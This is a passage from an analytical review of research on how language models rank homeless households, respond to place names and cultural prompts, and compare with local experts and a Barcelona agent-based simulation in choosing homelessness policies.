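Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues returned to the same St. Louis records in *Can LLMs Rank?* (June 2026), using three small models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. This time the rankings hardly changed between runs, with Kendall's tau between 0.85 and 0.93 in the results they reported on homeless households.

The same Llama model that produced nearly unrelated rankings in the first study scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on Kendall's tau. The first study used a different measure of similarity, but tau usually gives lower figures than that measure, so the change in measure can't explain the improvement.

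The researchers had revised the prompt several times to make the answers more consistent. The new version asked which household was more vulnerable, meaning which seemed more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after receiving help now. The models also had to give a short reason, which the researchers found made their choices more consistent, and a low randomness setting kept the answers from varying much. The study doesn't show how much each change contributed, but it suggests that the instability in the first study came partly from an unclear question.

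Some contradictions remained within each run. A model might put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which no ranking can satisfy. The researchers measured this with a coefficient, ζ (zeta), which is 1 when there are no such circles. In a large group, it is related to the share of circular trios, *r*, by a simple formula:

- ζ ≈ 1 − 4*r*

Choosing at random between the households in each pair would make a quarter of all trios circular and give a ζ of about 0. Llama's ζ for single adults was 0.93, so about 2% of its trios were circular. Qwen's ζ for families was 0.79, so about 5% were circular. Qwen still had the most stable ranking of families, which is possible because a model can repeat the same contradictions every time. The rank of households in circular trios depends partly on how the software resolves those contradictions.

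A stable ranking can also be wrong. The follow-up did not compare the new rankings with the VI-SPDAT or with caseworkers' decisions, and it used a general definition of vulnerability that included no rules from St. Louis. A model could apply that definition correctly and still rank the households differently from the city.

In a parallel test, the researchers did give the models a professional rule when asking them to rank 500 emergency patients: the five-level scale that nurses in American hospitals use to judge urgency. The rankings were about as stable as those of the homeless households, with a tau of about 0.90 for all three models. Nurses had already assigned each patient a level, but the study reports only how consistent the rankings were, so the results don't show whether the models followed the rule.

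### Comparing the studies

| Study | Local information in the prompt | What the answers were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán | Country, size of budget, national problems | Typical European spending |
| Yan and colleagues | City and neighbourhood, travel times and costs, neighbourhood data in some Chicago votes | A transport model fitted to each city |
| Pokharel and colleagues (2025) | Details of St. Louis households, without the city's name or rules | Vulnerability scores, caseworkers' allocations, lay judgements |
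| Pokharel and colleagues (2026) | The same details and a general definition of vulnerability | Other runs of the same model |

The budget and transport studies varied the place and examined how the answers changed, but neither consulted anyone who lived or worked there. *Street-Level AI* included local caseworkers' decisions but never varied the information the models had about the city. The Johannesburg test, though small, varied the local context and also drew on local people's judgments.

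The three lines of research also supplied different kinds of context. A list of national problems shows which issues matter in a country. Travel times and costs describe the consequences of each option, which makes the choice easier even if the model's training data didn't cover the city. A household's questionnaire describes the person in need but not the city's policy on whom to help first. A model could use one kind of context well and another badly, so GPT-4o's sensible use of the travel figures doesn't conflict with its nearly identical budgets for Spain and Germany.

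St. Louis would be a good place to combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers could have a model rank the same households twice, once with the general prompt and once with the city's rules for setting priorities. Past allocations shouldn't be the only comparison, because they depended too much on which flats were available. A few caseworkers could also each rank a sample of 30 households, the number the follow-up used for its smaller tests. Their rankings would show whether the rules had brought the model closer to local practitioners, and how closely the practitioners agreed with one another.

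## What a place name does to a model's answers

A place label is the name of a city or country in a prompt, without any facts about it. The experiments that best isolate its effect concern countries and survey answers, so they apply to city policy advice only by analogy. Most compare models with the public rather than with experts, and none covers housing or shelters. But they are much larger than the Johannesburg test, which used 20 scenarios and had no wrong-name check. One of the larger experiments includes that check.

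### Knowledge that a label brings out

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to show that a model can have local knowledge without applying it.

In one study, seven models answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two first names was more common "here". The models did better when the question was in English and began "I live in", followed by a country, than when it was in the local language and named no country. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it was larger for smaller models. It was 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compared with 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

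A single local word, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, closed much of the gap. The Barcelona dilemma in the homelessness study contains many such words, including Plaça de les Glòries and Sant Adrià.

Adding a country to the prompt also made the models' short stories more alike, and a language model acting as judge rated them more stereotypical. The increase in similarity was small, from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means the stories have the same meaning.

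### Adding a country to a survey profile

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) measured how much a country's name adds when a model imitates survey respondents. Wang used 42 questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects such as trust in the police, immigration and life satisfaction, and covered 30 countries with 685 respondents each. Each prompt described one real respondent, asked one question and required a numerical answer. Wang then averaged the answers.

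Each question has 30 simulated country averages to compare with 30 real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the model tends to rank the countries backwards.

When the profile contained only a person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation across the 42 questions was −0.03. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Germany" raised it to 0.52. The median was also 0.52 when the prompt named the country but gave no personal details, so the country's name accounted for nearly all of the increase.

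Wang then added details about education, income, politics, migration and household, but none consistently improved the result. With all 20 characteristics in the profile, the median was 0.44. Adding household income lowered the correlation, even for questions about income.

The place name did almost nothing to distinguish people within a country. In the main experiment, the median correlation between real and simulated individuals was at most 0.03, while an ordinary statistical model using five personal characteristics reached 0.21. Wang repeated one run and found that 95% of the language model's variation within countries was random.

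If city names work the same way, "Johannesburg" might help a model distinguish Johannesburg from Barcelona but not one Johannesburg charity from another. The analogy is loose, because a policy dilemma describes the options, and those details are more relevant to the model's answer than a respondent's marital status is.

### The wrong country

Wang also replaced the country name in every respondent's full profile with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. The table shows the median correlation with the respondents' real countries for the 29 questions where higher numbers mean more of what the question asks about.

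| Country in the profile | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Right name | 0.56 |
| No name | 0.40 |
| Wrong name | 0.34 |

Naming the wrong country in the prompt lowered the model's agreement with local experts compared with naming no country. The typical drop was about 0.10 per question, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.14, so the evidence for a drop is fairly weak. But it suggests that the model responds to the particular country named, not just to the presence of a sentence about location.

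Surprisingly, when the profile named the wrong country, the model's answers matched that country's answers hardly better than those from the respondents' real country. The difference was 0.01 and could easily be chance. The rest of the profile still contained traces of the real country, and the model may have produced a mixture that fit neither country. A prompt that names Johannesburg but describes another city's institutions could have the same problem.

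The model could also know how countries differ and still answer wrongly because it had the scale backwards. On some questions a low number means strong agreement, but most of the prompts gave only a range, such as 1 to 5, without saying which end meant agreement. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82, so the model ranked the countries largely in reverse order. Adding the country's name usually made the answers to such questions worse.

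Wang therefore explained in words what the lowest and highest numbers meant for 22 of the questions. The country's name then helped on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison, as well as on the ordinary ones. When prompts included the full profile and the clearer scale, the median correlation for the 22 questions was 0.65 with the country's name and 0.39 without it. The model had apparently associated the right opinions with the countries but misread the scale. This error is unlikely in the homelessness study, where models ranked policies "from most to least preferred".

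### Knowledge, reputation or a good guess

Wang concludes that the place name acts as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation about a country that hardly changes with details about a person. This would explain why the name produces a large gain, further details produce none, and individuals remain almost impossible to tell apart.

The model responds partly to the make-up of each national sample, such as its age or education, rather than to the country itself. This can't be the main explanation, since age and gender alone gave a correlation of about zero. But a simple classifier could identify the country from a full profile without the name 29% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing, because census-like categories differ between countries. That helps explain how the model reached a correlation of 0.40 without the name.

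Relying mostly on the country might also be sensible, if it predicts opinions better than anything else in the profile. Wang replies that a model that weighed the details in a profile properly wouldn't become less accurate when given more of them. This shows that the model weighed the details badly, but the country could still be the most important one.

The model's answers didn't match the countries' actual scores. If it had instead learned the results of real surveys, it should have reproduced those scores as well as the countries' order. With the full profile, its average answers were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. The typical differences between countries were only 28% of their real size.

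A model's knowledge of a country is hard to separate from its knowledge of the country's reputation. Wang cites research in which people agreed about the character of different nations, but their descriptions didn't match the personality traits that people in those nations reported. A model could learn such a reputation from the same texts from which it learns facts about the country. A model that favours tenants' cooperatives in Barcelona might be drawing on the record of housing projects there or on the city's image. If that image is accurate, agreement with local experts wouldn't show which of the two the model had used.

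### A comparison with neighbouring countries

Wang tested a much simpler method that used no language model, estimating each country's answer by averaging real survey data from the other countries in its region. The median correlation was 0.55, about the same as the model's best result of 0.52.

Estimates based on the neighbours were far closer to the actual scores, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model with the full profile. On a question scored from 0 to 10, those errors equal about half a point and almost two points. The neighbour-based estimates were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions, and adding each country's income per person improved them further.

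Researchers could make a similar comparison for homelessness policy by asking experts in Cape Town to rank the Johannesburg options. If the Cape Town experts' choices matched those of the Johannesburg experts more often than a model's did, a charity might learn more from a colleague in another South African city than from a model given only the name "Johannesburg".

Both of Wang's models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), and all the prompts were in English. Larger models might make better use of personal details and probably have more accurate knowledge of countries, but the evidence from stronger models concerns a different subject.

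### How large the differences should be

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models estimated how appropriate people in 90 societies would find 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers compared these estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people.

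All four models showed compression, meaning that they estimated smaller differences between places than the survey measured. The researchers calculated this from the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average:

- *k* = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages

A value of 1 means the differences are the right size overall, though the model could still put the wrong societies at the top and bottom. The correlation *r* shows whether the model has the pattern right. The last column combines the two values, as explained below the table.

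| Model | Size of differences (*k*) | Pattern (*r*) | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 91% |

Suppose someone already knows how acceptable a behaviour is on average across all 90 societies. They could assume that a particular society is average, or they could add the model's estimate of how that society differs. Adding the estimate changes the average squared error by a factor of:

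- 1 − 2*rk* + *k*²

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's average *k* and *r*, so it is only a rough guide. The estimated local differences would remove about 2% of the squared error for GPT-5 and none for Claude. Noise in the survey makes the models look slightly worse than they are, but correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

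The formula also shows that compression can reduce error. For a given *r*, the error is smallest when *k* equals *r*, because estimates based on weak information should be cautious. All four models had a *k* above their *r*, so on average their differences were too large for how poorly they matched the survey's pattern. Stretching GPT-5's differences to the size in the survey would make its squared error 46% larger than if it had predicted no differences.

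GPT-4o's nearly identical budgets for Spain and Germany may be an example of compression, but more varied budgets would be better only if they differed in the right ways.

### What models know about most places

The models were much better at judging which behaviours are acceptable within a society. In a typical society, their estimates across the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. They also spread these ratings more widely than people did, so reluctance to use the ends of the scale doesn't fully explain the compression in their other answers.

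A model can therefore seem to understand a society mainly because its answers reflect what is true in most societies. GPT-4.1 may likewise agree with the homelessness experts partly because it can identify policies that are weak in general.

Models' accuracy about local differences also varied by subject. GPT-5's estimates of differences between societies had an average correlation of 0.62 with the survey for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. The researchers found that models did better on behaviour that people often consider vulgar, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in such behaviour. Wang suggests something similar about the European survey, where the model did well on trust in institutions, which has a large literature, and worse on how safe people feel at night. If the pattern holds for cities, a model would be more accurate about Johannesburg's court cases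 than about the rules of its shelters.

About 70% of participants in the survey of everyday norms were students, and the samples did not represent whole populations. To check whether the high share of students explained the poor results, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students. Its correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 with an ordinary prompt.

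Asking in the local language helped modestly. In the 16 societies where the researchers tried it, the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in the size of differences between societies shrank by 22% to 69%. The added differences weren't always accurate. Across Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, using the local languages brought the pattern closer to the survey for only two of the four models. No model identified how Algeria and Saudi Arabia differed, in either English or Arabic.

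### The place a model assumes

The effect of naming a society also depends on how the model answers when none is named. With no society in the prompt, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. Claude's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second.

However, these default answers were closer to the models' own descriptions of the United States than to the norms surveyed there. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their surveyed norms matched a model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

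Models showed similar defaults on other tasks. In *LUCid* (2026), models answering questions that depend on location mostly assumed a Western setting instead of asking where the user was. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), three models described city scenes with and without instructions to take a regional perspective. The descriptions written without those instructions most resembled the ones written from the perspective of Europe and Northern America.

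The country a model assumes by default changes with the language of the question. When Wang and Suresh required a single answer to questions about public rules, 74.5% of the answers to English questions relied on American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese questions relied on Chinese ones. All seven models showed this pattern, whether made by an American or a Chinese company. A Johannesburg charity that writes in English and doesn't name its country therefore risks getting advice based on American institutions.

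This suggests that naming the city should matter more for some cities than for others. If a model already assumes an American city, naming South Bend gives it little new information, while naming Johannesburg corrects a mistake. The Johannesburg test may therefore have found a larger effect than a test in South Bend would have.

### Asking a model to answer as a citizen

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested it with the sentence "You are a citizen of X" and ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. They turned the answers into a point on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. They then measured how far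 that point was from the point for real people in each country.

The sentence reduced the average distance for all five models, as the table shows. The last column gives the best result from software that rewrote the instruction automatically.

| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of X" | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
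| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The gains were largest for countries where experts' answers were far from the models' default answers. With an optimised instruction, GPT-OSS 120B's answers moved only 0.14 closer to those of experts in the United States but 4.29 closer to those of experts in Jordan. Similarly large gains were common in African, Asian and Latin American countries.

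The software optimised the instruction by having one model suggest new wordings, trying them, and keeping those that brought the answers closer to the survey. It used 80% of the countries for this, and the researchers tested the result on the rest. Compared with the simple sentence, the best method reduced the distance by 59% for Llama 4 and by 19% to 25% for Gemma and the two GPT-OSS models. For Llama 3.3, no optimised instruction beat the simple sentence.

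A charity couldn't easily copy this method, because the software needs known answers as a target. Large surveys supply them for national values, but only a few experts have ranked the homelessness policies. Eren and colleagues also warn that moving a model's answers closer to a country's on a two-dimensional map may not improve its policy analysis, because two different sets of answers can share the same point.

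### Where cultural prompting failed

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, had more mixed results with a different survey. They asked eight models 24 questions about work and personal life and combined the answers into scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The total distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences on all six.

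Without a country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, including both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, so an American default isn't universal. Naming a country changed the total distance across all eight models as follows:

| Country in the prompt | Change in distance |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
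| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

Japan and China started farthest away and remained relatively far off after these improvements. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. DeepSeek V3.1's answers, for example, were 209 points from the French scores and 60 from the American ones.

Some of these changes are smaller than they look, because the scoring formulas magnify small differences in answers. A one-point change in the average answer to one question shifts a score by 25 to 40 points. Scores for France worsened by an average of about 22 points per model, so a change of less than one point on a single question could have caused this. The finding that every model was closer to the United States is harder to dismiss, because the average gap was 72 points.

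Seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved farther from the named country in five of six cases. The related Llama 3.3 had the largest percentage gain from the simple sentence in Eren and colleagues' study. A place label that helps on one survey may therefore not help on another. The two studies used different versions of Llama, different countries and different questions, so they don't show which of these differences mattered.

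### From survey answers to recommendations

A place name can also change what a model advises someone to do. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times for each version of the prompt. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of its answers when the prompt was in English and gave no location. The rate fell to 6.7% when the prompt placed the patient in Tokyo and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. It was 40% when the prompt placed the patient in the United States, but a difference of that size from the 30% baseline could be chance.

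The prompt's language also changed the model's advice, although the model rated the illness about equally severe in all six languages Wong tested. It never recommended the emergency room for the Japanese prompt without a location. When Wong had the model translate that prompt into English before giving its advice, it recommended the emergency room 36.7% of the time, close to the rate for the original English prompt.

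Even when every prompt placed the patient in the United States, the rate ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. Wong's explanation is that the model uses language to guess the country and then follows that country's medical customs, but that alone would not explain why language still mattered when the prompt gave the country. The model may have treated a Chinese speaker in America differently from an English speaker, perhaps as a traveller or a recent immigrant.

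Wong's test is closer to policy advice than a survey is, because the model had to choose an action. It also shows how a place name could change the model's recommendation without changing its description of the problem. But Wong tested only one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctors in Tokyo or Mumbai judged the advice. Sending fewer patients to the emergency room could reflect good knowledge of local clinics, or it could delay urgent care.

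### Uneven knowledge within a city

A model can describe a city accurately as a whole and still leave out much of what is in it. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models to name restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. On average, 31.1% of the names didn't match any local restaurant in the researchers' database. Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and online reviews.

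The models never mentioned 94.2% of the real restaurants. Some omissions were inevitable because each answer could name only ten restaurants and a large city has thousands. In a fairer second test, the researchers supplied 100 real restaurants for each neighbourhood and asked the models to choose ten, repeating the request for 320 different imaginary customers. Invented names almost disappeared, but the average model still never chose 41.5% of the restaurants supplied.

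All five models left out the same 18.8% of restaurants, about nine times as many as expected by chance. Restaurants with more online reviews were more likely to appear, while the quality of the reviews mattered much less. Giving one model access to web search reduced invented names in only two of the five cities and didn't reduce the omissions.

Homelessness services may be even harder for a model to find than restaurants, because few people review shelters online. A charity that wants a model to consider a small local partner should name that partner in the prompt and describe what it does. The restaurant results suggest that this will help, but that the model may still favour better-known organisations.

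## Whether agreement with local experts means better policy

When GPT-4.1 and a local expert disagree, the agreement score doesn't show whose advice was better. Le Coz and colleagues looked at which kinds of policy each side favoured, described two disagreements in detail, and used a simulation of Barcelona to compare the effects of some choices. The model's policies did slightly better in the simulation, but for reasons that may have little to do with how they would work in the real city.

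### Capabilities the experts and GPT-4.1 favoured

The experts' top choices often aimed to restore practical reason and affiliation. Tools for the first included skills training and a say in how services are run, and tools for the second included peer support and integration into a community. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life, bodily health and bodily integrity. Le Coz and colleagues see this as a bias toward measures that reduce immediate danger and can reach many people. The experts were more willing to balance safety against long-term independence and social ties.

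All five capabilities are on Nussbaum's list, so neither preference is a mistake. But a charity that always followed the model would probably fund more clinics and guarded sites, and fewer training schemes and support groups.

The prompt may have contributed to the pattern by requiring GPT-4.1 to keep its reasoning very short. It is easier to say briefly that a policy saves lives than to explain how it helps people rebuild friendships. The comparison also relies on capability labels that GPT-4.1 wrote and on at most 20 scenarios per expert.

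### Safe parking in South Bend

One South Bend dilemma concerns people who live in their vehicles. GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park where they could stay safely. The local expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms.

The better choice depends on facts that the two options don't specify. Suppose the money would either run 30 parking places for a year or move ten people into rooms where they stay for four years. The car park would provide 30 person-years of safer parking, and the grants 40 person-years of housing. If people typically lost their rooms after two years, the grants would provide only 20. Someone who works in South Bend can probably estimate how long such tenancies last better than GPT-4.1 can.

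Research on homelessness gives the expert's choice some support. Willison and the OECD both favour long-term housing over temporary measures, though neither compared these two options. If GPT-4.1 had agreed with the expert here, its advice would probably have been closer to the research.

### A drug scene in Johannesburg

The first version of the study also described a dilemma about an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg. The expert's first choice was a surge in "broken windows" policing, in which police deal with minor disorder to try to prevent serious crime. GPT-4.1 ranked that option last and chose a supervised consumption site, where people take drugs with trained staff present who can respond to an overdose. The model's justification was that policing "risks rights for limited gain", while the site "saves most lives". The revised version omits this case.

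Le Coz and colleagues presented the case as a stark example of the difference in values, but it doesn't fit the general pattern. GPT-4.1 had labelled the policing surge with bodily integrity and the consumption site with life and bodily health, and it usually favoured all three values. The disagreement was about how to keep people safe, and perhaps also about whom to protect, since a policing surge is meant to protect everyone who uses the street, while a consumption site mainly protects drug users.

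The policing surge was also one person's choice. Johannesburg's two experts often disagreed, so a colleague might well have sided with the model.

### Research on consumption sites

There is good evidence that supervised consumption sites prevent deaths on their premises. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths on site (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025, *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*).

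Their effect on overdose deaths in the surrounding area is less clear. Garipy and colleagues found six studies since 2016, all from Canada. The two most rigorous covered British Columbia and Ontario and found no significant province-wide effect. Weaker studies found fewer deaths in some places, such as Edmonton, but not in others, such as Red Deer. In Toronto, deaths fell by 67% within 500 metres of a site. In a correction, Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) added that living near a site was still associated with fewer deaths after the Toronto researchers adjusted for neighbourhood differences.

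The sites' limited reach may explain the provincial results. In Ontario they cover less than 1% of the occasions when someone is at risk of an overdose. If those occasions are about as dangerous as the rest, even perfect supervision would reduce deaths in the province by less than 1%, which would be very hard to detect.

Garipy and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at particular groups, such as homeless people. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* summarises an earlier review in which most studies suggested that the sites protect against overdose deaths, but rates that review's quality as critically low.

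A Johannesburg expert might also worry about crime near a site. In *Toronto's Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime*, Panagiotoglou, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied the area within 400 metres of nine sites. Break-ins rose by about 50% when the sites opened, then declined by about 1.2% a month, a rate at which the increase would take almost three years to disappear. The increase was concentrated near two sites, and the researchers found no clear increase when they looked only at the two years before and after each opening. Robberies and bicycle thefts declined over time. Overall, the study gives little reason to expect a lasting rise in crime, though shopkeepers near those two sites might disagree.

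### Research on broken windows policing

The effect of broken windows policing depends on what the police do. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) reviews 59 tests of it and distinguishes two approaches. In problem-solving programmes, police work with residents and other organisations to change the places where disorder keeps occurring. Aggressive programmes rely on arrests, fines and street stops for minor offences.

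Problem-solving programmes reduced crime by about 25% compared with similar areas. The review gives 33%, but that appears to be how much higher crime was in the comparison areas. The estimate for aggressive programmes was a fall of about 9%, with a 95% interval from a 23% fall to an 8% rise, so they may have had no effect.

A "surge" sounds more like the aggressive approach, and GPT-4.1's phrase "limited gain" is a fair summary of the evidence for it. But only four tests examined aggressive policing at crime hot spots, which may well include drug scenes, and their combined result was compatible with anything from a large rise in crime to a large fall. The concern about rights in the model's answer is also reasonable, since Braga and colleagues cite studies that link New York's version of aggressive policing to racial disparities in arrests, police misconduct and the criminalisation of homeless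 people.

The evidence also comes from places unlike Johannesburg. Of the 59 policing tests, 51 took place in the United States and none in Africa. Canada's consumption sites operate under a federal exemption, and a Johannesburg charity would need to check whether South African law allows anything similar. The expert may have rejected the site on legal grounds, or because an earlier attempt had failed.

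The research therefore supports GPT-4.1's choice more than the expert's, although "saves most lives" is a stronger claim than the studies justify. Agreeing with the local expert would probably have improved the model's advice on safe parking but might have worsened its advice on the drug scene.

### The case for local experts as the standard

The best reason to compare a model with local experts is that they have information the model may lack. A policy can seem sound but fail because landlords won't take part or the shelter is already full. Experts who work closely with non-profits often hear about such failures before anyone writes about them.

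Experts are also more accountable than models. If experts in South Bend recommend a bad policy, they may damage their reputations and have to explain the policy to colleagues and to the people it harmed. This gives them a reason to be careful that a model doesn't have.

Local experts may also be more aware of who gets left out. Le Coz and colleagues report that the experts considered local sources of exclusion, such as ethnicity in South Africa and the position of religious minorities in South Bend. A model learns largely from online text, where bias against homeless people is common, as Karr, Smith and colleagues point out in *What is Behind Homelessness Bias?* In the Johannesburg case, however, the expert chose enforcement and the objection to it came from the model.

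### The case against

One or two people can't represent everyone who works on homelessness in a city, especially when they often disagree with each other. Their choices also reflect their politics. For an earlier study of Barcelona, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) asked non-profits that specialise in homelessness to help classify policies. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* classified fines for sleeping on the street as discrimination against the poor. A policing surge needn't involve such fines, but those advisers could plausibly rank it last, as GPT-4.1 did.

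The homelessness study has no data on outcomes either. The experts ranked policies that nobody had carried out, and nothing shows how well their past recommendations worked. Even a formal local review can get the facts wrong. In 2020, a report for the government of Alberta linked supervised consumption sites to crime, contrary to the published research at the time. Livingston (2021), in *Supervised consumption sites and crime*, found that the report had measured crime poorly and had not shown that the sites caused any change in it.

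The most serious omission is homeless people, whom the policies are meant to help. One of Nussbaum's ten capabilities is control over one's environment, which includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life. It is odd to judge policies by that list without asking homeless people to rank the policies. Asking them is feasible, since the A-Mark Foundation and a group of public policy students surveyed 100 homeless people on how they would tackle homelessness as mayor.

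Despite these objections, a charity with no other source of local knowledge should take expert judgement seriously. But a model's agreement with an expert is evidence of good advice only to the extent that the expert is likely to be right, and that varies with the question. Experts have a clear advantage in judging whether landlords will accept vouchers, and less of one in judging whether consumption sites prevent deaths.

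### How the Barcelona simulation works

Le Coz and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the experts' opinions. They used an agent-based model, which simulates many people, or agents, who follow simple rules. Aguilera and colleagues had built the model to study wealth inequality, using data on four Barcelona districts, and called it a proof of concept.

Each agent has 14 needs, based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy:

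- Physiological needs are food, shelter, sleep and health.
- Safety needs are clothing, financial security, employment and education.
- Belonging covers family, friendship and intimacy.
- Esteem covers freedom, status and self-esteem.

Each need has a level from 0 to 1, which falls slightly every hour. A table gives the amount by which each of 11 actions satisfies each need. A homeless agent can go to a reception centre, beg, invest in education or sleep on the street, for example. To choose an action, the agent calculates a score for each one by adding up this product for all 14 needs:

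- importance of the need × (1 − current level) × satisfaction from the action

The agent takes the action with the highest score, and that action raises the level of the need it satisfies. In the table, the reception centre has a value of 0.7 for shelter. If an agent's shelter level is 0.4 and the importance is 1, shelter adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the centre's score.

Turning a written policy into changes in this table used to require a person. Le Coz and colleagues instead used the language model DeepSeek-R1, which changed at least two to four values in the table for each policy, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the centre's shelter value from 0.7 to 0.73 would increase the 0.42 in the example to 0.438. This small difference can change which action an agent takes when two scores are close, and agents face that choice repeatedly.

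The researchers simulated the first, third and fifth Barcelona scenarios, in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had different first choices. Each run had 80 agents and lasted 1,450 hourly steps, or about two months. For each scenario, they ran the simulation ten times with the original table and ten times with each of the two policies, then compared the results.

### What the simulation found

The table shows the average levels for homeless agents in Scenario 1, the recovery-funds dilemma. The changes in brackets are relative to no policy, and some differ by 0.001 from the changes calculated from the levels shown because of rounding.

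| Needs | No policy | GPT-4.1's policy | Expert's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 0.786 | 0.805 (+0.019) | 0.782 (−0.004) |
| Safety | 0.957 | 0.988 (+0.032) | 0.983 (+0.026) |
| Belonging | 0.821 | 0.842 (+0.021) | 0.785 (−0.036) |
| Esteem | 0.939 | 0.977 (+0.037) | 0.966 (+0.027) |

In Scenario 3 the two policies had almost the same effect, differing by at most 0.003. In Scenario 5 GPT-4.1's policy did better in all four categories. The largest gap was again in belonging, which rose by 0.014 under the model's policy and fell by 0.016 under the expert's.

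Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the model's policies seemed to meet homeless people's needs in a more balanced way. Their significance tests compare each policy only with no policy, but the published averages and standard deviations allow the two policies to be compared with each other. In Scenarios 1 and 5, the gaps in belonging are about 9 and 6 times their standard errors, far too large to come from random variation between runs. In Scenario 3, none of the gaps is significant.

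The study's *p*-value of 0.036 for the fall in belonging under the expert's policy in Scenario 5 looks doubtful. An ordinary t-test on the published figures gives about 0.28, so that policy may not have reduced belonging compared with doing nothing.

In the simulation, GPT-4.1's policies won twice and tied once. With only three pairs of policies, this could easily be luck. Running each policy ten times doesn't make this stronger evidence about policymaking in general, because the runs repeat the same three comparisons.

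### How DeepSeek-R1 affected the result

The ten runs for each policy all appear to use the same altered table, so they show how much the results vary by chance once DeepSeek-R1 has set the policy's effects, but not how much the results would vary if it had set different effects. If it had raised a different value by 0.03, the expert's policy might have won. The researchers could have checked this by having several models and some of the experts translate each policy independently.

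DeepSeek-R1 may also share GPT-4.1's preferences. Most of the models in the homelessness study, including DeepSeek V3 from the same company, tended to make the same choices. If DeepSeek-R1 also preferred GPT-4.1's policy, it might have unintentionally given that policy more generous effects.

The fall in belonging may result from how the simulated agents divide their time. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to identify the needs that a policy improves and to make small changes to the matching values. If it only raised values, neither policy made any action less satisfying. But agents have limited time, and leisure is the only action in the original table that satisfies the need for friendship. A policy that made education more attractive could have led agents to spend fewer hours on leisure, which would lower their belonging. In that case, the fall would be very weak evidence about whether real tenants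 would lose touch with their friends.

### What the simulation leaves out

The 11 actions available to a homeless agent do not include going home, so DeepSeek-R1 had to represent container flats, Housing First placements or a land trust by adjusting actions such as visiting a reception centre or a hospital. The policies that the experts and GPT-4.1 disagreed about differ mainly in the kind of home they offer, and the table cannot represent that difference.

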